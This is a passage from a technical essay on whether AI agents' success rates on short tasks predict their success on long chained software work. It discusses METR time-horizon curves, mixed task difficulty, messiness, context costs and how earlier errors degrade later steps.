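The result depends on how the types are arranged. If each step is drawn at random, the chain succeeds 36% of the time, which matches the calculation from the average rate. A chain with exactly ten steps of each type does slightly worse, at 35%. On this account, the average rate on short tasks is a reasonable guide to varied workflows but underestimates average success on repetitive ones. If the agent that succeeds on 97% of four-minute tasks always succeeds on 97% of task types and always fails on the other 3%, it would complete 0.4% of chains of 180 randomly drawn tasks, but 97% of chains that repeat one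 randomly chosen type 180 times. Real projects are probably somewhere in between, since the steps of one project share a language, a codebase and a set of tools.

The same thing can happen with METR's tasks. Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper, where he noted that some tasks may simply be riskier per minute than others. In one case the mathematics is short. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard λ, and the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*. The average success rate on tasks of length *t* is then

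$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-\lambda h}\, d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

This is exactly METR's curve with β = 1. Although each task has a constant hazard, the curve for the whole collection has a declining hazard.

Zhao proves more generally that any METR curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or from tasks whose hazards rise. In Zhao's model, a curve with β = 0.8 fits a within-task shape of 0.8, 1 or 2 equally well. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, then fitted a single Weibull curve to the results, the estimated shape was 0.53. That is lower than Hamilton's estimates for most AI models, even though no simulated task had a declining hazard. So the estimates below 1 that convinced Ord don't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

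Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between the explanations. Several attempts at one task would often give different results if every task of a given length were equally hard, but they should mostly agree if some tasks are easy for the agent and others hopeless. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. If human time determined the success rate and runs were otherwise independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. This is good evidence that difficulty varies a lot among tasks of the same length, and it fits GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many two-hour tasks.

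Zhao also uses repeated runs to test whether the hazard changes within a task. If a task has a constant hazard, succeeding at it twice is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a version twice as long. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1 succeeds at 24-hour tasks 33% of the time, so with constant hazards, two attempts at the same 12-hour task should both succeed 33% of the time. That rate would be higher if hazards rose within tasks and lower if they fell, because the second half of a long task would then be safer than a fresh start.

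Zhao found no clear evidence in the main analyses of METR's data that the hazard falls over the course of a task for any model. For the five best models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten best models, but the results did so for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated.

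These findings warrant some caution. Zhao assumes that repeated runs on a given task are independent, and that tasks vary in difficulty to the same degree at every length. The test also treats a long task as a short one that keeps going. If tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people, the data would look the same as if the hazard rose within each task. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, although the author checked the results. The claim that a declining curve doesn't require a declining hazard is better supported, because the integral above is enough to show it.

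METR's curve therefore can't refute or confirm the multiplication rule. Even if success rates multiplied perfectly within every project, the average curve would still decline more slowly than an exponential. A user who knows only an agent's average success rate on short tasks could also be very wrong about a particular chain.

### How a few tasks shape the curve

METR showed how much failures on easy tasks can distort the fitted curve by altering the results for Claude Opus 4.6. It counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, then fitted the curve again. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

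Without those failures, the curve could stay high for longer and then fall more steeply through 50%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2, most of the way to the figure Ord found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So the ratio for Opus 4.6 was very low in large part because of failures on tasks under 15 minutes. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because it was closest to the limit of METR's suite, which has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve.

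The version of the model that failed more often on short tasks had the longer 50% horizon. A long 50% horizon is therefore poor evidence that an agent is reliable on the short steps of a chain. The 80% horizon is more informative, though it comes from the same fitted curve.

METR also tried replacing the curve with alternatives, including the Weibull, a curve that leaves much more room for surprising results on very easy and very hard tasks, and methods that assume no particular formula. Among reasonable choices, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by about 2. For recent models, the alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of this.

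Errors in the human times are another reason to distrust the slope. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task labelled as one hour may take 20 minutes or three hours. Each point on the curve then averages over easier and harder tasks, which flattens the curve just as mixed difficulty does. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating backwards. The correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, but METR is very unsure about its size.

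METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily beyond that. On held-out tasks, their estimates beat a version of METR's method on all 12 of the measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

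The multiplication rule fits this flat region poorly. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks. If a 20-minute task were made up of ten of them, the rule would predict 35% success. But if difficulty is about the same at both lengths, the agent should succeed on close to 90% of 20-minute tasks. One possible reason is that many of the tasks in this range that take people longer don't contain more places to fail. For example, reading instructions takes up a large share of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. Whatever the reason, the time a task takes people is a bad substitute for its number of steps in the range where people would want to use short tasks to predict longer ones.

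Parts of the curve can also be based on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. Such a sudden fall doesn't look like an effect of length. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model for that kind of work. If so, the slope of this model's curve partly reflects the subject of the longer tasks. A METR employee replied that the growth in horizons over time doesn't depend on the formula, and that a deliberately crude straight-line fit gave the same exponential trend. That is a fair defence of the trend, but not of the shape of a single model's curve, which is needed to predict success on a chain of tasks.

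### Work where length matters less

Outside METR's suite, success may barely depend on task length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to score responses from 41 language models to more than 12,000 examples of text-based work from across the US economy. Scores ran from 1 to 9, and a score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the response without edits. The models reached that score 60% of the time.

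The paper's title contrasts two ways AI could spread through work. If success falls steeply with task length, a modest improvement can take models from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them, which workers would experience as a crashing wave. If the curve is fairly flat, success rates rise gradually on short and long tasks together, more like a rising tide. Mertens and colleagues found a flat curve. When a task took people ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27 (equivalent to a β of 0.12), which would lower a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points.

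If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, its success rate on tasks ten times as long would be about 53% on this curve, 18% on METR's curve with β = 0.83, and 0.6% with a constant hazard.

Mixing strong and weak models doesn't seem to be the main reason the curve is shallow. The slope was similar for large and small models (0.32 and 0.23) and almost identical for older and newer frontier models. In about half of the job families, success did not show a statistically significant decline with task length. The workers reported the task lengths themselves, however, and errors in those reports would flatten the curve for the same reason that errors in METR's human times do.

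The kind of work probably matters more. Each model produced a single piece of text, which a worker judged as a whole, and didn't have to run commands or build on its own earlier changes. A worker may accept a report with one weak paragraph, but an automatic test will usually reject a program with one wrong line. Mertens and colleagues offer a derivation in which the slope reflects the number of steps that depend on one another, though their findings don't rely on it. If the derivation is right, a report that takes a day doesn't have many more of these steps than one that takes an hour.

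METR's results are the better guide to software workflows, because its agents had to act in an environment and their work had to pass tests. But the comparison shows that task length alone is a poor predictor of success. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their data, success is about 72% at two minutes and 60% at three hours. Someone who treated a three-hour task as ninety two-minute steps and multiplied their success rates would have predicted that the models would essentially never succeed.

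## Whether long software work is made up of short tasks

Multiplying the success rates of 90 two-minute tasks to estimate success on a three-hour task makes sense only if the longer task is made up of those short ones. METR's results can't show how much long work can be divided this way, because METR avoids tasks that people could easily split up. Its long tasks may therefore understate how well agents do on long work that splits easily. Software teams have some work of this kind, such as updating the same outdated call in hundreds of files.

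### Length and difficulty

Suppose two jobs each take a programmer eight hours. In one, the programmer corrects 480 configuration entries at a minute each. In the other, a program crashes about once a day, and the programmer spends almost the whole eight hours finding the cause, then changes one line. By the multiplication rule, an agent that succeeds on 99.9% of one-minute corrections would finish all 480 about 62% of the time. Its success rate on those corrections is almost no help in predicting whether it could fix the crash, because the hard part is finding the cause. HCAST includes tasks like the second job, such as fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

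*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates the amount of work in a task from how deeply its stages depend on one another. A hundred independent renames are a lot of work with little dependency. Moving a program to a new data format may have only four stages (the schema, the storage code, the interface and the client), but each builds on the one before. The difficulty of a single stage is a third factor, which depends on the agent's tools and feedback. The same restructuring of code can be easy when a failing test points to the problem and hard when no feedback arrives until the final integration.

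Human time combines all of these into one number. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* expresses doubt that this can work in general, since factoring an enormous number and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult in ways that have no obvious common unit. The problem is less extreme within software, but it exists. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, its collection of freelance programming work, did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. The METR researcher who relays this result says he still doesn't know why.

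On computer-use tasks, difficulty for people and difficulty for agents differ most on the tasks that people find easy. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) grouped tasks by predicted human time and by the average partial score of five models. Of the tasks predicted to take a person less than 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard for the agents and only 11.1% were easy. Length did matter, since 76.3% of tasks over two hours were hard for the agents, but so were many of the tasks that are short for people.

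The number of actions an agent takes is also an unreliable measure of a task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may be a sign of trouble on a short task. One shell command can also edit hundreds of files, so the 480 corrections might take a single step. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the smallest number of useful actions that would complete the task. That number is eight for finding and buying a pair of headphones for under $200, but nobody knows it for most software projects.

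Some failures on long tasks also come from a limit set by the tester. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, normally stops agents after 100 steps. When the limit was raised to 200, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of perfect results on the hard tasks rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. Its efficiency per step stayed about the same, which suggests that it was still doing useful work after step 100. Many of its failures at the lower limit happened because it ran out of steps, so they don't show that it was unable to do long tasks.

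### Five minutes for someone who knows the code

The best evidence on whether real work contains short tasks comes from a small study that Kwa and colleagues ran on METR's own code. They took five recent issues (written requests for a fix or a change) and split one in two because it covered separate pieces of work. Three models attempted the six jobs, and outside contractors attempted four. The code's maintainers then reviewed each solution as they would a colleague's. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

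The table shows the four jobs for which there are both maintainer and contractor times. The last three columns give each model's average score.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting script that crashed on a missing path | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Smaller half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
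| Add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Reweight runs in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maintainers spent about five minutes on each of three of these jobs, so the jobs are close to the limit for a short task. The models did well on two of them but failed all of about 30 attempts at the third, writing the comments. GPT-4o's average of 0.02 suggests that at most one attempt came close. Any of these models can easily write a comment in a Python file, so the hard part must have been knowing what the comments should say or getting all ten files right in one attempt. The study doesn't establish which.

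Kwa and colleagues concluded that contractor times predict the models' results better than maintainer times do. That seems right on the whole, because the models did far worse on the five-minute jobs than their success rates on the rest of METR's suite would suggest. But contractor times don't explain the result on the comments either. Contractors took 69 to 93 minutes on each of the three five-minute jobs, yet o1 averaged over 0.8 on two of them and zero on the third, the comments.

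The widely quoted finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers is based on only these four jobs. The lowest ratio comes from the reweighting job, where the contractor's solution scored only 0.25, and one of the other ratios comes from a slightly different version of the job. Contractors took roughly 14 to 19 times as long on the three jobs where the maintainers would merge their work.

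The maintainers had context, meaning knowledge that experienced staff use but that is missing from the instructions and unfamiliar to most outside experts. The reweighting issue had only a title and one sentence, stating that the procedure did not reweight runs. A maintainer would know which procedure and file were involved and what the weights were for. The contractors often did not know the tools and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (DVC is a program for managing data). The models had knowledge of the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

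The short tasks in a programmer's working day are hard to count because a short task has to be self-contained. A programmer's diary might well list dozens of five-minute jobs, but those jobs take five minutes only for someone who already has the rest of the project in mind. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark tasks usually need much less context than an average task in the middle of a larger project.

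The time needed to learn unfamiliar code seems to matter mostly on small jobs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to public code, annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors, who had not spent those hours, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes rated at under 15 minutes. On two fixes rated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours, which is within the estimate. Six fixes are a very small sample, but the pattern is what we would expect if a newcomer needs a roughly fixed amount of time to get started.

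If much of the time spent on a short task goes to learning the code, dividing a project into short tasks can add a lot of work. For example, if a newcomer needs 75 minutes to learn the code and then five minutes for each fix, one newcomer would make twelve fixes in two and a quarter hours. Twelve newcomers making one fix each would need sixteen hours in total. An agent that starts every step with an empty memory also has to learn the code each time, though it reads much faster than they do.

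Even self-contained tasks have some of this overhead. In METR's recordings, people spent time on instructions, submission, and reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port, which took over a quarter of their time. They would do much of this only once in a continuous project.

Context can also mislead an agent. Kwa and colleagues altered a task that took people 24 minutes, in which the agent searches a set of documents for a fact in "the AR report". They gave the files meaningless names and stopped naming the report in the question. People then needed 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly. This result comes from a single task.

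### Messy work

Real projects also differ from benchmark tasks in ways that have little to do with length. Kwa and colleagues scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task on 16 such differences and called the total its messiness. A task gets a point if, for example, it provides no way to check an answer, if its environment changes while the agent works, or if it depends on a resource that can run out. It also gets a point if a fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work.

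On HCAST, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function, and each test of the function used up part of a limited supply.

The suite has few tasks that are both short and messy. Several of the 16 factors can hardly apply to a task that takes seconds. For example, answering a question about file names leaves no time to make an irreversible mistake and be affected by it later. The near-perfect scores on short tasks come from clean tasks, but a step in the middle of a project may be both short and messy. An edit to a live database, for instance, could take a minute and be impossible to undo.

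The 8-percentage-point figure is only a rough guide to messier work. METR's tasks average 3.2 messiness points and none scores above 8, while Kwa and colleagues put writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. Extending the straight line that far would predict success rates below zero. The raters also chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect. Messy tasks tend to be long as well, which makes the effects of messiness and length hard to separate.

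Messiness doesn't seem to have stopped agents from improving. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and cleaner halves, although the messier tasks remained harder. This is encouraging for moderately messy workflows, but it provides little evidence about work with 10 or 12 messiness factors, since METR had no such tasks.

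### Why agents fail on long tasks

There are several explanations for why agents do worse on longer tasks, and they imply different results when an agent has to chain together steps it can already do. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a writer with experience at METR, describes most of these explanations.

The simplest explanation is that agents make random slips. Every action carries a small risk of error, and longer tasks need more actions. If slips were the only cause, the multiplication rule would hold even for steps the agent knows well. The agent would fail at a different place on each attempt, so retrying would often work. The writer thinks random slips are definitely part of the answer, but notes that they don't easily explain why time horizons differ so much between kinds of work.

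Missing skills would produce the same average success rate as random slips. An agent that never slips but cannot do 1% of the kinds of step in software work would succeed on jobs made of randomly chosen steps about as often as an agent that slips 1% of the time. But it would complete any chain made only of steps it can do, however long, and it would fail any other chain at the same step on every attempt. Repeated runs in METR's data agree strongly, which fits missing skills better than random slips, although other differences in difficulty could also explain the agreement.

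*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* considers whether models fail because long tasks need specialised know-how that is hard to look up. METR's longer tasks include many challenges in cryptography and machine learning. The writer thinks a lack of such know-how is unlikely to explain failures on METR's tasks, because models seem to know those fields well, but that it could matter a great deal for large projects elsewhere.

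Training may also make agents less reliable late in long tasks. Short tasks are easier to create, and a developer can train a model on many more of them for the same computing budget. A model that has rarely seen the thousandth action of a job may perform it less competently, even if the action is simple. If so, an agent would get worse over a chain of familiar steps even before it made any errors, and restarting it with a short summary should help. The model's own errors could make the decline steeper, a separate effect that experimenters have measured directly.

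If agents fail at long tasks because they plan poorly, the prediction for chains of short tasks is much more hopeful. Long tasks require an agent to choose subgoals, divide its time and give up on approaches that aren't working. A supplied list of steps removes most of that burden, so the agent should do nearly as well on the list as on its separate items, though it would still do badly when given only the overall goal. The same applies to taste, such as judging whether a design will be easy to maintain, if someone else has already made those decisions.

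In one *Odysseys* task, Opus 4.6 had to plan a birthday weekend in New York. It used 140 of its 200 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May, never opened the pages with the baseball details it needed, and ran out of steps before writing the summary. None of the steps it missed looks difficult.

Wang and colleagues also found planning failures in a larger sample of more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models. They lengthened tasks either by inserting necessary steps or by combining independent tasks. As tasks got longer, failures of planning and memory came to dominate, including forgetting a constraint from the instructions. A language model classified most of the failures. It agreed well with a human annotator on a pilot set of 40 runs, but as Peng and colleagues note, agreeing on a label doesn't prove that the label identifies the cause. The tasks covered websites, operating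 systems, databases and simulated robots, so they are only partly about software development.

Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by two older models and found a different mix of causes. Of 31 failures by GPT-4 1106, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early, often by submitting an answer before looking at all the relevant code, and only 6 came from a poor plan or choice of tools. Giving up early could itself be a planning problem, or a habit from training on short tasks, so these counts don't show which explanation is right.

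All four explanations are probably partly true, in proportions that vary with the model and the work. Missing skills and poor planning are less worrying for someone building a workflow out of steps that an agent reliably completes, because choosing the steps carefully can avoid gaps in skill and a good list of steps can avoid much of the poor planning. Random slips and scarce training on long tasks would remain as causes.

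### Who writes the list

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls it absurd to conclude that an AI able to do every one-second task could automate the whole economy, even though any larger task can in principle be split into one-second pieces. Once the work is split, each piece depends on context from the others, and when the result is wrong, somebody has to find out which piece caused it.

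For some jobs, writing the list of short tasks is nearly all of the work. In the case of the daily crash, an agent would almost certainly complete the short task of changing line 212, but nobody could write that instruction without spending the eight hours first. Peng and colleagues similarly warn that a benchmark that starts an agent at a prepared checkpoint, with a stated goal for the next stage, may reveal where the problem is or how to divide the work. They recommend testing agents both with the stages given and with only the final goal, and they want experts to write or review the stages.

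Dividing the work also takes time, even when it is obvious how to divide it. In METR's pull-request study, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each solution. At that rate, delegating a job they could do themselves in five minutes saves time only if they can write the instructions in under a minute and a half and the agent succeeds on its first attempt. If half of its attempts are acceptable, the reviews alone take seven minutes on average. Easy jobs were quicker to review than hard ones, so reviews of five-minute jobs probably take less time than this, but a person who delegates work in pieces this small may still save very little.

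Larger pieces of work need fewer instructions and reviews. But METR warns that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

An agent can divide a long project into short tasks itself, and on some long projects it already does this well. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, tests whether models can recreate whole programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. *MirrorCode* estimates that the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. No person divided the project into stages, so the agent did whatever planning was needed.

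The original gotree is public, and the model may have seen its code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they did, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for success. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at the time with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs.

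MirrorCode's tasks are long but have very little messiness. The program to be copied already exists, so its output defines what the new version should do, and a toolkit with 40 commands is easy to divide into parts. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR employee said that MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of the tasks already in METR's suite. MirrorCode shows that an agent can do some work that would take a person weeks when the goal is exact. A team that is still deciding what its program should do has to make those decisions before a person or an agent can list the parts to build.

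## How earlier errors affect later steps

Even with a good list of steps, an agent has to carry them out one after another, in files it has already changed and with a record of its earlier actions in view. The multiplication rule assumes that this makes no difference. Let $X_i$ be 1 if step *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $p_i$ be the step's isolated success rate. The assumption is that, whatever happened in the earlier steps,

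$$P(X_i = 1 \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}) = p_i$$

The equation assumes that steps are statistically independent, meaning earlier successes and failures don't change the chance of success on step *i*, and that this chance is the same as when the agent gets the step alone. If an agent's success rate falls from 99% to 90% over a long run, whether or not it has made any errors, its steps are still independent, but multiplying the success rates it has on isolated steps would overestimate how often it finishes.

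The equation can fail in at least three ways. An early step may leave behind an error, such as a broken file or a wrong number, that later steps start from. The agent's own errors may stay in its context (the text the model has in view) and make new errors more likely, even on steps that don't use the faulty results. A long context can also hurt performance, even if everything in it is correct.

If every step has to succeed, the first error fails the whole chain, and its effects on later steps can't lower the success rate further. So if each step's test catches every error, wrong states and error-filled contexts can't make the multiplication rule overestimate success, though a long context still can. In practice, a step can pass and still leave errors behind. An agent may run four wrong commands before the fifth one works, and the wrong ones stay in its context. A test may also miss an error,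 which then becomes part of the next step's starting state.

### A wrong state passed on

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a ledger of 400 records to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode off. For each record, the model had to write the record's number, its code, the sum of two integers and a copied token. In 20 runs, it numbered all 8,000 records correctly. Serval then repeated the test but added 10 to one of the record numbers in the model's earlier output. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false number, and its count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 records later. When Serval put the true count before each new record, the model returned to it within two records in every run.

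After the change, the model still added one correctly each time, but the resulting numbers were wrong. Someone who looked only at the numbers would think it had lost the ability to count halfway through.

The same thing happens in software work. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed it was in the right place and wrote every page in the wrong folder. It found out only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there. The agent may have written each page well. Its success rate at writing pages in isolated tests would not have predicted the failure, because those tests start from a correct state.

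### A context full of errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they are given the plan and the knowledge they need, so that they only have to execute the steps. The knowledge was a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. The plan was the word or words given to the model in each turn (one message to the model and one reply). The model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

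Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as how often the model updates the total correctly for one word, whether or not the total it started from was right. Turn accuracy is the same measure for a whole turn, which may include several words. Task accuracy is how often the model has made no mistakes up to a given point. Suppose the total should be 50, but an earlier mistake has left the model at 60, and the next word is worth 5. If the model answers 65, it has done the step correctly but still failed the task.

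With one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs. Reaching that point by turn 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

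The first turn is an easy baseline, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. But the models were also almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or add two given numbers. They slowly got worse when they had to add each new number to a running total, and did worse still when they also had to look up that number. Testing each operation separately would therefore have missed most of the difficulty.

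Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. Earlier wrong totals can't explain this, since turn accuracy doesn't depend on whether the previous total was right. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the history contained more errors, even though the number of turns and the format stayed the same. This is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context. A plausible reason is that language models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong answers that may be another wrong answer.

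Larger models lasted for more turns, and they did better at turn 100 when the history was correct. With a correct history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at that turn. But they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. At this length, greater size largely solved the problem of a long context but not self-conditioning.

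Earlier errors had little effect on Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training rewards correct answers over likely continuations. They also found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which would limit the influence of the errors. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have the same effect.

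When asked to recheck the running total in every turn, Gemma3 models did better at first but used up their context sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the recheck. Hiding all but the last few turns from the models worked better. This suits the task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is rarely true of a software project.

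In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. The table shows results for four models that reason before they answer. The last column gives the failure rate per word that, by the multiplication rule, would produce 80% success at that length.

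| Model | Words added with at least 80% accuracy | Implied failure rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions, so very long chains of easy steps are possible. This is only an approximate error rate for single steps, because the test scored just the final sum and the model could correct slips in its reasoning. Adding a list is also unusually easy for a long task, since a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two-by-two matrix multiplication, where order matters. Models that answered without reasoning first could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped a lot. All four models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones can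 probably go further.

### A context that is merely long

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested models on much more text than a hundred short sums, using documents of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), counting both the input and the required output. Each document was a long set of records, and the model had to write out every record after applying a simple operation, such as doing a sum, sorting a few identifiers, replacing codes with words or rearranging a table. The models had no tools and were instructed not to reason first.

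DeepSeek V4 Flash was the most accurate of the seven open-weight models that completed the full test. The share of records it got exactly right fell from 0.909 at 4,000 nominal tokens to 0.554 at 128,000. Averaged over all models, accuracy fell by 62.8% in relative terms.

How far scores fell depended heavily on the operation. At the longest context length, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.961 on arithmetic but only 0.262 on tables. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.952 on arithmetic, 0.233 on sorting and 0.170 on tables. Context length alone therefore gave little indication of whether most records would be right or wrong.

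DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of the 240 longest documents (17.1%) without error. If each record had an independent 55.4% chance of success, a document with hundreds of records would almost never be error-free. So the errors must have clustered in some documents, just as failures clustered in some tasks in METR's repeated runs.

Even when the models gave a wrong answer, they usually seemed to perform the right operation. In the sorting task, they often sorted the wrong identifiers correctly. Willette and colleagues conclude that the models can perform the operation but read the wrong item from the context.

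However, that evidence comes from lists without record numbers, where the scorer matched answers to records by position. If a model skipped record 50 and sorted everything after it correctly, every later answer would count as wrong, so one omission can look like hundreds of misreadings. This would be a case of passing on a wrong state, namely the model's position in the list. Record numbers help a model keep its place and also stop one omission from spoiling the later scores. Without them, accuracy on sorting and code lookup at the longest length was about two-thirds lower.

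This test also doesn't separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, because a model's earlier errors stay in its context as it continues. Serval's ledger offers a small check on this. Its model also had to recognise codes it had seen before. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the failure rate at recognising codes still rose from about 0.1% per step in the first 200 steps to more than 1% afterwards. The size of the rise is very uncertain, because each of the two computers that ran the test recorded only five failures after step 200.

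The late steps were also harder. Near the end, a code might repeat one from 300 records earlier, which is impossible near the start. Late edits in a software project can be harder for the same reason, since edit 300 may depend on a decision made at edit 20. An isolated test of edit 300 would usually state that decision in its instructions, which removes the difficulty.

The length of extra text may matter less than its content and position. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model's context at step 100 was only about 14% longer, but the model lost count in all 20 runs, which it never did without the block. Its error rate on codes and sums did not clearly change. This was one small model with its reasoning turned off, so we can't infer how often this happens to current agents, but the result shows that the same extra text can ruin one part of a step while barely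 affecting another.

### From running totals to software

A competent coding agent would write a short script for any of these tasks, such as adding 2,000 numbers or sorting a long list, and the script would handle the last row as reliably as the first. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary, but not sufficient, for long real-world tasks. Calling it necessary seems too strong for agents that can run code.

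Software agents can also look things up again. Serval's model took its count from its own earlier output, whereas an agent that has the wrong name for a function can search the code for the right one. This should make some wrong states easier to correct than in the artificial tasks.

Software is also harder because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, real agents have many possible actions and may have several correct plans, so errors can arise in more ways. Once other parts of a program call a faulty function, an agent can't ignore it the way reasoning models could ignore wrong totals in their context. Reasoning may therefore prevent self-conditioning but still leave the agent with broken files to repair.

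Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks that were more realistic than the artificial tasks. They judged that something like it occurred in about 48% of failures in a simulated household, 33% in online shopping and 20% in general research questions. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent that didn't know the right search term would do the same, and nobody replaced the errors in these runs with correct actions to see whether the agent then did better. The artificial tasks show that a near-perfect success rate on isolated steps can fall when the steps are chained, but not how far it falls in software work with current reasoning models.

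### Recovery

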